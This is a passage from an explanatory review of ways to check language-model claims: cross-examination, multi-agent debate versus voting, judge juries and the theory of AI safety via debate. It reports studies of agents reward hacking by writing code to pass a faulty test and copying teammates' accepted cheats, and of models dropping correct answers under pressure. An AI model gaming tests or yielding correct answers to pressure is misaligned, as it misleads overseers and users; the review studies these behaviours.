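Repeated questioning can also lead a model to abandon a justified refusal. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models medical questions with two options, then introduced the remaining options one at a time and asked whether the model would stick or switch. In one version, the first pair included the right answer. In another, every medical option was wrong, so the model had to keep choosing "none of the above" to be correct.

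On difficult cases from medical journals, GPT-5.2 chose the right answer and kept it to the end 76 per cent of the time, nearly as often as it picked it from a full list (78.5 per cent). It chose and kept a correct "none of the above" only 49 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's rates were 52.5 and 19 per cent respectively. Guo and colleagues also report how far these refusals fell from a single-message baseline, but the final rates are safer to use because their tables give the same baselines for refusals as for right answers, which is probably a mistake.

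Some of the switching was sensible. After correctly refusing one wrong option on these cases, GPT-5.2 accepted the right answer 93 per cent of the time and another wrong answer 20 per cent of the time. Qwen3-32B accepted right and wrong suggestions at about the same rate, 47 per cent, so its switching didn't indicate which suggestion was right.

Challenging a model without giving an argument or evidence rarely corrects a wrong answer. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters changed 42 and 43 per cent of their right answers to wrong ones after a challenge, but corrected only about 13 per cent of their wrong ones. At those rates, a model that began with 80 right answers out of 100 would end with about 49. *Not One Belief* (2026) found the same asymmetry for short factual answers, where neither challenging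 a model nor asking again corrected its mistakes.

The wording of a reply can mislead an examiner too. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, sent 14 models scripted objections to their answers on subjects such as health, law and history. The models apologised in a third of their replies, but in 59 per cent of those they kept the original claim. An examiner should therefore compare the claims themselves and ignore the apologies. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8 per cent of replies and DeepSeek 7B in 40 per cent. The study did not separate true claims from false ones, so the models may sometimes have been right to abandon a claim.

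Letting the respondent finish its reply may also help. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), Qwen3-4B abandoned 38.7 per cent of its right answers when a length limit cut off its reply to a challenge, and 12.4 per cent when the reply was complete. Harder questions probably lead to longer replies, so the limit may not explain the whole difference.

### What a contradiction can prove

If a respondent says that a hotel's reception is open all night and later says that it closes at ten, at least one of the statements is false. The contradiction doesn't show which one, and a respondent that readily changes its answers when challenged may have been right the first time.

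How much a contradiction counts against the original claim depends on how often true claims lead to contradictions as well:

$$\frac{P(\text{false}\mid\text{contradiction})}{P(\text{true}\mid\text{contradiction})}=\frac{P(\text{false})}{P(\text{true})}\times\frac{P(\text{contradiction}\mid\text{false})}{P(\text{contradiction}\mid\text{true})}$$

In the invented table of 100 claims near the beginning, 75 per cent of false claims and 12.5 per cent of true ones are rejected. If contradictions appear at the same rates, the last fraction is 6, and a contradiction raises the chance that a claim is false from 20 to 60 per cent. If the respondent gives way so easily that half of the true claims also end in contradiction, the fraction is 1.5 and the chance rises only to 27 per cent.

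The absence of a contradiction is weaker evidence for a claim than it seems. At the original rates, it lowers the chance that the claim is false from 20 to about 7 per cent. But if all the false claims are self-consistent errors and only 10 per cent of them lead to contradictions, a claim that passes is still about 20 per cent likely to be false, even though the transcript may look very reassuring.

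Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, conclude that existing detectors mostly detect consistency, not correctness. They give an example in which two versions of Llama 3 8B make the same mistake about which antibiotic to give a pregnant woman. When Ganesh and colleagues shuffle the options, one version changes its answer, while the other always picks tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. A consistency check would catch only the first version's mistake. They also recommend caution about a correct answer that changes with the wording of the question, since the next user may word it differently.

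Consistency is not a good test for choosing between models either. Althoubi cites a measurement by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48 per cent of the graduate-level science questions where more than 80 per cent of its answers agreed. The answers came from students' runs, with no record of the exact model version. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), models that applied medical concepts more consistently were more vulnerable to a set of known medical mistakes than less consistent models with similar benchmark scores. But within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict where the model would go wrong.

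A second model with different training can expose some errors that the first model repeats, but two models that learned the same myth will agree on it. A model with no information about the hotel in Lisbon could also invent consistent details, such as a night porter, a bell and a side entrance, so the traveller would still have to call the hotel to check.

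## Cross-examination inside a travel-booking dialogue system

In *LM vs LM*, an examination ends with a verdict on a single claim. A booking system stores the claims it accepts and acts on them, so one wrong verdict can affect many later turns. In July 2026, Zhao and colleagues published such a system, VLK-RL ("Verified LLM-Knowledge empowered RL"; RL is reinforcement learning). A language model guesses what a traveller needs, and the system uses a version of the *LM vs LM* procedure to decide which guesses to keep.

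### How a false value spreads

Booking software usually keeps a dialogue state, which works like a form with a slot for each detail, such as the hotel's price range or the number of guests. After each turn, the software fills in or changes some slots and copies the rest from the previous turn. If the form for the traveller to Lisbon wrongly lists two guests, the software searches for double rooms, quotes the price of one and books it. Each step matches the form, so none reveals the mistake.

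*On Tracking Dialogue State by Inheriting Slot Values in Mentioned Slot Pools* (2022) gives the example of a form that can inherit the wrong number of train passengers turn after turn. To fix this, it lets the model reject an inherited value and work out a new one from the conversation. If the user has also asked for a restaurant table for six, the model can infer that six people will take the train. That inference could also be wrong, since some of the diners may already live at the destination.

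*Efficient Dialogue State Tracking by Selectively Overwriting Memory* (2019) measured the effect of inherited errors. A program that built each form from its own previous form got the whole form right 53 per cent of the time. When given the correct previous form, it did so 81 per cent of the time. Wrong forms were therefore 2.47 times as common when errors could carry over. Part of that increase comes from counting the same error again at each turn, but the error would still spoil a booking.

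### From a guess to an action

In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a user wants to travel alone from London to Cambridge on Wednesday morning. The system offers a train at 09:15. The user asks only for the train's details and mentions a plan to visit the Cambridge University Botanic Gardens.

The respondent receives the conversation and the current form, with instructions to identify the services involved, collect the known facts, infer values for the empty slots and rate its confidence from 0 to 1. Here it infers that the gardens are on Bateman Street and that a hotel booking would be for one person on Wednesday.

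The judge sees the conversation and these proposals. It questions the respondent for up to five rounds, as in *LM vs LM*, and then marks each proposal true or false. To check the hotel proposal, it might ask whether the user has mentioned staying overnight. The user hasn't, and someone who takes a morning train to see a garden may well go home that evening.

A program called the mapper then turns the accepted proposals into entries the database can use. If a value isn't in the database, the mapper replaces it with the valid value closest in meaning, so "NYC downtown" could become "Manhattan". If the similarity score is below 0.7, the mapper drops the proposal instead. This ensures that entries are valid but not that they are correct, since "two guests" is a valid entry even when the booking is for one.

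Finally, a policy chooses what to do next, such as asking for a detail or making a booking. Zhao and colleagues trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. The policy earned 60 points for completing everything the user wanted, lost 30 for failing, and lost one for every turn. Conversations were limited to 30 turns. The per-turn penalty encourages the policy to act on a good guess instead of asking a question.

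In the example, VLK-RL mentions Bateman Street, offers a single room for Wednesday and asks about parking, and the user accepts the room. A PPO policy without a language model asks where the gardens are, later asks for the hotel date and the number of guests, and takes two more exchanges to collect the same details. VLK-RL's offer serves as a check because the user can decline it. If the policy had booked the room immediately, the judge's verdict would have been the only check. The published algorithm adds accepted values to the form at every turn but has no step for removing one that the judge accepted by mistake.

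### Tests with simulated users and with people

Zhao and colleagues tested VLK-RL on two collections of dialogues. MultiWOZ 2.1 has more than 10,000 conversations covering seven services, including trains, hotels and restaurants. Frames has travel-planning conversations in which the parts of a trip depend more closely on one another. A simulated user pursued goals drawn from these collections. A conversation succeeded if the system gave all the information requested and its bookings met the user's conditions.

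In a separate trial, 30 annotators talked to the systems without knowing which was which and judged whether each conversation succeeded. The table shows success rates as percentages. GDP-Zero, which plans ahead by prompting a language model, was the strongest competing system in the simulations.

| System | MultiWOZ, simulated | Frames, simulated | MultiWOZ, people | Frames, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
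| PPO without a language model | 38 | 42 | 29 | 26 |
| GDP-Zero | 60 | 59 | 41 | 39 |
| VLK-RL with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model | 72 | 72 | 51 | 51 |

In conversations with people, VLK-RL failed about half the time, and its lead over GDP-Zero is less certain. Each annotator held three conversations per collection. Even if that means three with every system, or 90 per system, a ten-point difference has a standard error of about seven points and could easily be due to chance. The lead over PPO is larger and more convincing.

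PPO may have been a weak baseline, though. The simulations used *ConvLab-2*, a toolkit from Tsinghua University and Microsoft Research. Its documentation lists a success rate on MultiWOZ of 71.7 per cent for PPO, almost the same as VLK-RL's, and 81.3 per cent for a policy of hand-written rules. Those results come from an older version of the simulator, so they aren't directly comparable. But policy gradient, a simpler learning method, scored 32 per cent in the documentation and 29 per cent in Zhao and colleagues' tests, so the change of version doesn't obviously explain why PPO scored so much lower in their tests.

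### How much the questioning adds

The best evidence for cross-examination comes from removing it and leaving the rest of the system unchanged. Zhao and colleagues also tried replacing it with a threshold on the respondent's own confidence. One version accepted proposals with confidence above 0.85, and another adjusted the threshold during training. The table shows results on MultiWOZ, in per cent except for the last column.

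| Check on the proposals | Precision | Recall | F1 | Success | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-examination | 66.3 | 84.3 | 71.8 | 72.1 | 17.4 |
| None | 45.5 | 76.2 | 52.5 | 49.0 | 21.3 |
| Fixed confidence threshold | 62.5 | 81.9 | 67.8 | 60.0 | 21.2 |
| Adaptive confidence threshold | 67.3 | 86.4 | 72.4 | 67.0 | 21.2 |

Precision, recall and F1 here measure how well the system supplied the information the user requested. They don't measure the judge's verdicts.

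Cross-examination raised success by 23 points, while the adaptive threshold raised it by 18 without a judge. Conversations with cross-examination were also nearly four turns shorter, but the adaptive threshold scored slightly higher on precision, recall and F1. That method adjusts the threshold according to F1 on a set of validation dialogues, which may partly explain its good F1.

Zhao and colleagues attribute that lead to overconfidence, since a false inference made with high confidence will pass the model's own threshold. This is plausible because ChatGPT's answers expressed certainty about most of its false claims in the tests by Cohen and colleagues. It doesn't explain why the threshold version completed fewer tasks even though it was slightly better at supplying the requested information. Cross-examination also uses more model calls. A fairer comparison would be with a method that uses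 the same number of calls to ask for the missing values in several separate sessions and keeps only those that recur.

The unchecked version succeeded 49 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for PPO alone, so the guesses seem to have helped on balance even without checks. The mapper mattered about as much as the judge, since success fell to 51 per cent when the policy received the accepted proposals as encoded text instead of database values. Having the language model write the database values itself, with up to 20 attempts per turn, brought success back to 71 per cent but took 8.4 times as long to run.

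### Failures counted by hand

Zhao and colleagues also sampled 200 user goals from MultiWOZ and labelled the failures in the resulting dialogues by hand. With cross-examination, the share of dialogues containing a hallucination fell from 23.5 to 6.5 per cent. Inconsistencies fell from 22.0 to 7.5 per cent, and violations of the user's conditions from 17.0 to 5.0 per cent. Zhao and colleagues don't report whether the labellers knew which dialogues had used cross-examination.

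In one of the paper's examples, the system without cross-examination recommends an invented restaurant, "King's Garden Bistro". In another, it describes a guesthouse as cheap and in the north of the city, then as moderately priced and in the centre. In a third, it books a restaurant that closes at 8:30 pm for a user who wanted one open after 9 pm. A database lookup could have caught all three mistakes, but the judge has only the conversation, the proposals and the respondent's answers. It can detect a conflict with what the user said earlier, but it would probably miss an invented closing time that the respondent repeats consistently, as happens with self-consistent errors in other tests.

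The counts also don't show how often the judge wrongly accepts or rejects a proposal, so the gain could come from accurate verdicts or just from accepting fewer proposals.

They also do not show whether errors became more frequent as a conversation went on. *Improving Dialogue State Tracking through Combinatorial Search for In-Context Examples* (2025) separates values that the model got wrong in the current turn from wrong values carried over from earlier ones, and that classification would help here. Researchers could also repeat the 2019 experiment with VLK-RL, supplying the correct form at every turn in half of the runs. If the gap between the two halves were smaller with cross-examination than without it, that would be direct evidence that questioning limits the build-up of errors.

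The three language models in these tests, Qwen2-7B, Qwen1.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini, are small or old. A current model might make fewer of these mistakes, leaving the judge less to correct.

### One model in both roles, or two different models

By default, VLK-RL uses the same model as respondent and judge. Zhao and colleagues argue that a shared way of reasoning makes real contradictions easier to find, while a different model may reject a proposal only because it reasons differently. As evidence, they report that two Qwen models did slightly better than either mixed pair. Below are their MultiWOZ success rates, in per cent, for these three pairings and for two copies of GPT-4o-mini.

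| | Qwen1.5-14B as judge | GPT-4o-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-14B as respondent | 72.1 | 70.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini as respondent | 70.9 | 68.1 |

These figures don't support the argument. Qwen did better than GPT-4o-mini in both roles, with either partner, which is enough to explain why the Qwen pair came first. The same-model pairs averaged 70.1 per cent and the mixed pairs 70.6, a difference too small to mean much.

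Larger studies support using a different model as the checker. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured the gain from a checker as the share of accepted answers that were right, minus the share of answers that were right before checking. Gains were largest when the checker came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Checkers also accepted more wrong answers when the solutions resembled their own.

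Self-checking helped some older models, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, but barely helped Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. Lu and colleagues suggest that the newer models already check themselves as they work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 per cent of Qwen3's answers and 73 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's, but in only 1 to 2 per cent of the older models' answers. VLK-RL's older Qwen models may therefore have gained more from examining themselves than a current model would. However, the checkers in Lu and colleagues' study gave a verdict without asking questions, and questioning could reveal contradictions that a single verdict misses.

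Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, isolated the effect of a model judging its own mistakes. Six small models that read images answered medical questions, then judged wrong answers from all six without knowing who had written them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own, even after accounting for some checkers being more lenient and some wrong answers being more convincing. In a second test, models revised their answers over five turns using their own verdicts as feedback. Depending on the data set, 67 to 96 per cent of the answers that started wrong were still wrong at the end and had the checker's approval.

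Having the model solve the problem again without seeing its first answer didn't help much, because it repeated essentially the same error 79 per cent of the time. Jin and colleagues got better results by narrowing the question. Their method finds a visible difference between the answer and a rival answer, has a new session describe that detail without seeing either answer, and judges the answer by that description. It lowered false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that hides the answer from the checker. A judge in a booking system could similarly ask a new session which nights the user has said they need a hotel, without revealing that the form lists Wednesday.

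Some evidence supports the worry that a different model adds noise. When Song had models review another model's work, 187 of their 1,995 false alarms appeared to come from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer reported that a feature or tool known to the original model did not exist. Checkers also differ in strictness. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements when it checked programming work. But the mistakes of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16 per cent on research tasks and 21 per cent on programming tasks, so a second model could catch many errors the first one misses.

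### Later systems with stronger evidence

No later booking system seems to have adopted VLK-RL's whole procedure. The most similar systems give the checker something to compare a claim with. *CLAIR-Fin* (2026), a system for financial questions, tests whether the source material supports a drafted claim before an opposing model attacks it. If the material doesn't support the claim, the system tries once to repair it. A claim that still lacks support skips the debate and gets the label "insufficient evidence". This check would stop an unsupported statement about a hotel's reception, however consistently the respondent defended it.

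*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compares a "Tribunal", in which models play several roles, with a single judge given the same evidence, a comparison that VLK-RL lacks. It also asks the single judge five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and takes the majority verdict. These repeated runs show how much verdicts vary when only the order changes, and so how large a difference between procedures must be to be meaningful.

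Software can also limit what goes into the stored record. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) studies agents working through projects with many steps. The software marks a step as done only when it has a valid receipt, even if the agent says it has finished. The paper compares several ways of using this record to influence a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters that did not write out its reasoning. The model completed 38 per cent of projects without error when it had only the conversation, and 55 per cent when it also saw an accurate checklist. Telling it at each turn what the record implied raised the figure to 84 per cent, and blocking actions that conflicted with the record raised it to 98 per cent.

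Blocking also raised the same model's success on an airline customer-service test from 39 to 54 per cent. But in another test, where the software had to judge from free text whether an action was due, enforcing its judgement made a smaller model do worse than it did with the conversation alone. VLK-RL's inferred constraints are closer to this second case. A receipt can prove that the system booked a room, but no similar record shows that someone visiting a garden on Wednesday wants to stay the night, so the system would do better to ask before it books.

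## Groups of models that discuss and then vote

In VLK-RL, one judge makes the final decision. A group of models can instead compare answers and decide by majority vote. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known version in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Several copies of one model answer a question separately, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers over one or more rounds, and then vote. Most later papers also call this debate, although it has no opposing sides and no judge.

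In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of the model correctly works out that there are 595 gems. The other fails to solve the problem with algebra, tries a few numbers and answers 225. After reading the correct solution, it correctly gives 140 rubies but miscounts the emeralds and answers 560. In the third round, it also answers 595.

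Du and colleagues tested three copies of GPT-3.5 on 100 arithmetic problems and 100 school maths problems. In arithmetic, a single copy was right 67 per cent of the time, a majority vote without discussion 69 per cent, and a discussion 82 per cent. In school maths the figures were 77, 81 and 85 per cent, though the difference between the last two could be chance. Sometimes every copy was wrong at first and the group still found the right answer, which a vote on the first answers cannot do. But the copies changed their answers easily, and some groups agreed on a wrong answer and confidently said it was correct. Prompts that made the copies less ready to change their answers led to slower agreement and better answers.

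### Discussion against a plain vote

A discussion uses many more model calls than a single answer, so it may do better just because of the extra calls. *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) compared the accuracy and cost of different methods using GPT-3.5 on seven sets of questions. No method did best on all seven. On medical exam questions, Medprompt did best of the original methods and cost less than discussion. It combines separately reasoned answers without any discussion. Smit and colleagues also tested the methods with settings chosen on other data sets, as a user with a new kind of question would have to do. Medprompt and a plain majority vote then did best on the medical questions. On the other sets, Du and colleagues' procedure did worse than a single answer.

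The results depended heavily on how readily the models agreed. One method has an "angel" that answers, a "devil" that disagrees and a judge. Telling the devil to agree 90 per cent of the time moved the method from worst to best on the medical exam, although Smit and colleagues had picked that percentage using some of the same questions. On trick arithmetic problems, however, more disagreement helped.

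*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested whether discussion improves on voting alone. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven tests, and their votes were counted before and after discussion. With Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer was right 62 per cent of the time on average, an immediate vote 72 per cent, a vote after two rounds of discussion 69 per cent and one after five rounds 68 per cent. Discussion also used more computation, since the immediate vote needed only the first answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, the immediate vote again beat discussion, by 77 to 74 per cent, but the whole gap came from the arithmetic test. On the other six tests, the immediate vote and the vote after two rounds both averaged about 73 per cent.

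### Why discussion might change nothing on average

Choi and colleagues explain their result with a mathematical model. Each copy gives every possible answer a weight and picks one at random in proportion to the weights. It then reads the group's answers, including its own, and adds one to each answer's weight for every copy that gave that answer.

Suppose five copies each have a total weight of 10, with 6 on the right answer. Each is right with probability 0.6, so on average three of the five answers are right, and the weight on the right answer becomes 9 out of 15, which is 0.6 again. In a lucky round with five right answers it rises to 11 out of 15, or 73 per cent. In a round with only one, it falls to 7 out of 15, or 47 per cent. With a total weight *S*, a share *p* on the right answer and *n* answers to read, the expected new share is

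$$\frac{Sp+np}{S+n}=p$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Some groups move towards the truth and others away from it, and the movements cancel out.

Voting helps in this model. If five independent answers each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right 68 per cent of the time. Discussion can remove that gain because the answers stop being independent. If the copies all came to agree while their average accuracy stayed at 60 per cent, their vote would also be right only 60 per cent of the time.

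The proof assumes that the answers a copy reads are, on average, as accurate as its own, which is reasonable for identical copies that all read one another. It also assumes that a copy counts answers without weighing the arguments for them, which is much more doubtful. In the gem problem, one copy supported each answer, so counting would have given no reason to prefer 595 to 225. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this proof with a theorem by Hu and colleagues, who assume that models infer an underlying concept from one another's answers. Under their conditions, discussion can improve on the first vote.

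Choi and colleagues also tried an artificial version in which any copy that reached the right answer had to keep it. Qwen's average rose to about 83 per cent, so in ordinary discussion the groups often had the right answer and lost it. This version needs the answer key. Two versions that used the majority's answer instead improved on ordinary discussion but did not beat the immediate vote.

### A test with equal numbers of answers

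Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, matched the budgets more closely. They compared three copies answering in three rounds, which produces nine answers, with a vote over nine separate answers. The table shows average accuracy in per cent for 23 open models.

| Test | One answer | Discussion | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| School maths | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
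| Academic multiple choice | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

The difference between discussion and voting was statistically significant only on common-sense tasks. Discussion processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total as voting, because the copies had to reread one another's answers. Nearly all of the benefit of discussion came from the first exchange.

The copies changed wrong answers to right ones in 7.6 per cent of cases and right answers to wrong ones in 4.0 per cent. Their answers therefore improved on average, contrary to Choi and colleagues' model, but using the same budget for nine separate answers worked equally well.

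In their first runs, Ferreira and colleagues found that discussion scored 1.8 points below a matched vote, and they nearly reported that result. Some transcripts had exceeded the software's length limit, so the models returned empty answers, which were counted as wrong. When the researchers raised the limit, the gap disappeared. Other experiments may have the same fault.

### Conformity and drift

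A discussion takes place over several turns, so a wrong answer from the first round is in every model's context in the second. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that models switched from right to wrong answers about as often, and in many cases more often, when the prompt promised a reward for being correct.

Mixing models does not prevent this. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a team of Qwen and Llama models answered hard academic questions. At least one member had the right answer to 74.7 per cent of the questions before the discussion, but to only 65.0 per cent afterwards. When each member instead reviewed its own answer alone, the figure rose to 81.3 per cent.

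Long discussions can also make a group's answers worse. In *Stay Focused*, Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) had three copies of Llama 3.1 70B play different experts and hold discussions of seven turns each. They scored the group's answer after every turn and called a fall in the score "problem drift". On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, 8.7 per cent of discussions ended with a worse answer than they had after the first turn and 4.0 per cent with a better one, so accuracy fell by 4.65 percentage points.

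Drift occurred at some stage in 7 to 21 per cent of discussions on tasks with checkable answers, and in 75 to 89 per cent when the task was to translate, summarise or paraphrase. The second range probably overstates the harm, because those tasks are scored by similarity to a reference text, and harmless rewording can lower the score. Between 9 and 45 per cent of drifting discussions recovered, depending on the task.

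Eight people read excerpts from 170 drifting discussions. The most common fault was lack of progress (35 per cent), followed by poor feedback (26 per cent). Once the models had agreed and had nothing useful to add, they tended to make small changes that made the answer worse. In 99 per cent of discussions the models first agreed within two turns, so a real system could usually stop well before the seventh turn.

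Becker and colleagues also used a model to detect drift. It caught 57 per cent of cases, but only 15 per cent of its alarms were correct. Redoing the flagged turns still reduced the loss of accuracy from 4.65 to 2.59 points.

### A jury with shared mistakes

Groups can also check answers instead of producing them. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models as judges of whether solutions to maths, science and general reasoning problems were right. Each judge saw the question, the solution and a reference answer. The best judge, Phi-4, agreed with the answer key in 89.55 per cent of 64,824 cases.

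Laddha and colleagues then formed every possible three-member jury from the top five judges. The best jury scored 89.61 per cent. The gain of 0.06 points is smaller than the sampling error, and the jury cost three times as much to run. If its members had erred independently, their majority would have been right about 97 per cent of the time. The members must therefore have shared nearly all of their mistakes, although a few of these may be errors in the answer key.

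Letting the judges criticise one another made them less accurate, and no group did as well after discussion as its strongest member did alone. The most accurate group, three copies of Qwen3-4B, scored 87.04 per cent, against 87.81 for a single copy. The best group of different models scored 84.52 per cent, 3.29 points below its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a verdict of right or wrong gives the models little to discuss, so a confident wrong verdict can easily sway a judge that was right. They tested only one discussion procedure and no model above 14 billion parameters. The judges also had a reference answer, which made the task easier than checking a claim that nobody has verified.

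### Copying a teammate's cheating

Models can also pick up bad methods from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to satisfy a test and to report any task they could not complete. Most of the 17 experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7 per cent of the time when it worked alone.

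In teams, each agent could read what its teammates had submitted in the previous round. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked "accepted" in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the rate from 96 to 68 per cent. Approval therefore affects how often agents cheat, but so does the example itself, because agents can copy it to pass when every honest attempt fails.

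An AI reviewer did not stop agents from copying cheats. It rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied a cheat that had no label, compared with 82 per cent when the cheat was marked as accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, even though every network contained a planted cheater, so the spread depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model, as Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

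The reviewer experiment suggests that in cross-examination, a rejected claim can keep doing harm if other models can still read it. However, the experiment involved cheating, which is different from an honest mistake, and Vaid planted most of the first cheats. Vaid did not test whether deleting the rejected code would help.

### When a group is worth its cost

*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a discussion to beat a vote: at least one model has to propose the right answer, and the group has to recognise it when most members are wrong. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), a majority vote among models from three companies was right 74.3 per cent of the time. Adopting the minority's answer whenever it was right would have raised this to 84.3 per cent.

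Using different models helps with the first condition. Ferreira and colleagues found that some mixed teams of weak and middling models beat their best member by ten points or more on knowledge questions. But voting alone was enough to get this benefit. Across 80 teams of three different models, a vote over nine answers was right 89.4 per cent of the time and a discussion 88.4 per cent. *PACE* (2026) points out that a well-known earlier study favouring mixed-model discussion compared discussion only with single answers, not with a vote.

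The case for discussion is stronger when members have different information. Suppose three models consider whether the hotel in Lisbon has an all-night reception, and only one has read the hotel's website. The other two could outvote it in an immediate vote, but a discussion would let it quote the website, which might change their answers. The comparisons of discussion with voting described here don't test this, because all the members worked from the same material.

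They also provide little evidence about the strongest current models. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because one that already gets nearly every question right leaves little room for discussion to help. The better method may also depend on model size. *L-MAD* (2026) reports that in legal reasoning, models with 30 billion parameters or more generally did better by negotiating a shared conclusion, while models with about 8 billion did better by voting.

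Most of these tests score one short answer at a time. Voting at every step worked for the Towers of Hanoi, where each step has one right move, but votes on a travel plan or a program are harder to count because two good answers seldom match. A discussion could combine the best parts of several plans, or it could put the same early mistake in every model's context.

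## Formal theory of debate and its assumptions

A debate before a judge, unlike a group discussion, rewards each side for exposing the other's mistakes. Since 2018, researchers have tried to prove when this incentive is enough for the side arguing for the correct answer to win.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the basic game. Two debaters, who can be people or programs, see a question and each give an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and they cannot both gain by misleading the judge together. A model would train by playing both sides many times and being rewarded for winning. It could then answer questions directly, without a debate.

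The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle whether this is true in any given case. Neither debater has to lie in their game, since both may give the same answer.

In their first example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends one in Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A full comparison would also cover other factors, such as beaches and weather, but the judge hears a single line of argument. That is enough if both sides play well, because a debater who had a better objection would have used it. Similarly, a beginner can tell who won a game of Go between two experts by counting the score, without understanding the moves. Judging a debate is usually harder than scoring a game of Go,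 though. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) concedes that few problems come in the form of a two-player game.

### Checking one branch of a long calculation

Counting primes shows how one disputed step can settle a long argument. There are 18 primes from 1 to 64, but suppose Alice says there are 19. Under the rules, she must split the range in half and give a count for each half. Bob picks the half whose count he says is wrong, and Alice must then split that half the same way.

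| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 | 11 in 1–32, 8 in 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 | 4 in 33–48, 4 in 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 | 2 in 49–56, 2 in 57–64 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 49–52, 1 in 53–56 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 | 0 in 49–50, 1 in 51–52 |
| 51–52 | 1 | 0 | 51 is prime, 52 is not |

The judge never sees the column of true counts. The judge only checks that each pair of numbers adds up to the count above it and, at the end, whether 51 is prime. It isn't, because 3 × 17 = 51, so Bob wins. Alice can't avoid losing by splitting her count differently, because two correct counts never add up to a wrong total. If she had said 18 at the start, she could have given correct counts at every step, and Bob would have lost whichever half he chose.

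Six splits are enough for 64 numbers, and 30 for a billion. The judge's work grows very slowly, but Bob has to know at every split which half is wrong.

### What the 2018 theorem says

Complexity theory classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, *H*, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. A judge working alone can then answer the questions in the class P. If one model proposes a solution and the judge checks it, the judge can handle NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. Each further turn of debate adds another layer. Alice has a winning strategy on question *q* if

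$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\,\forall x_3\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3,\dots)=1$$

In words, Alice has an opening statement *x*₀ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further reply, and so on until the judge accepts her case. The theorem is that, if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for whom perfect play gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps, provided the state at each step has a short description.

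The proof assumes that the debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power and that the judge is an algorithm that never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect trained models to solve all of PSPACE.

The method for simulations also fails when the simulation involves chance. Alice could report that a hundred coin tosses all came up heads. The whole series is practically impossible, but each toss is plausible by itself, so Bob can't win by pointing to any one of them.

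### A debate about handwritten digits

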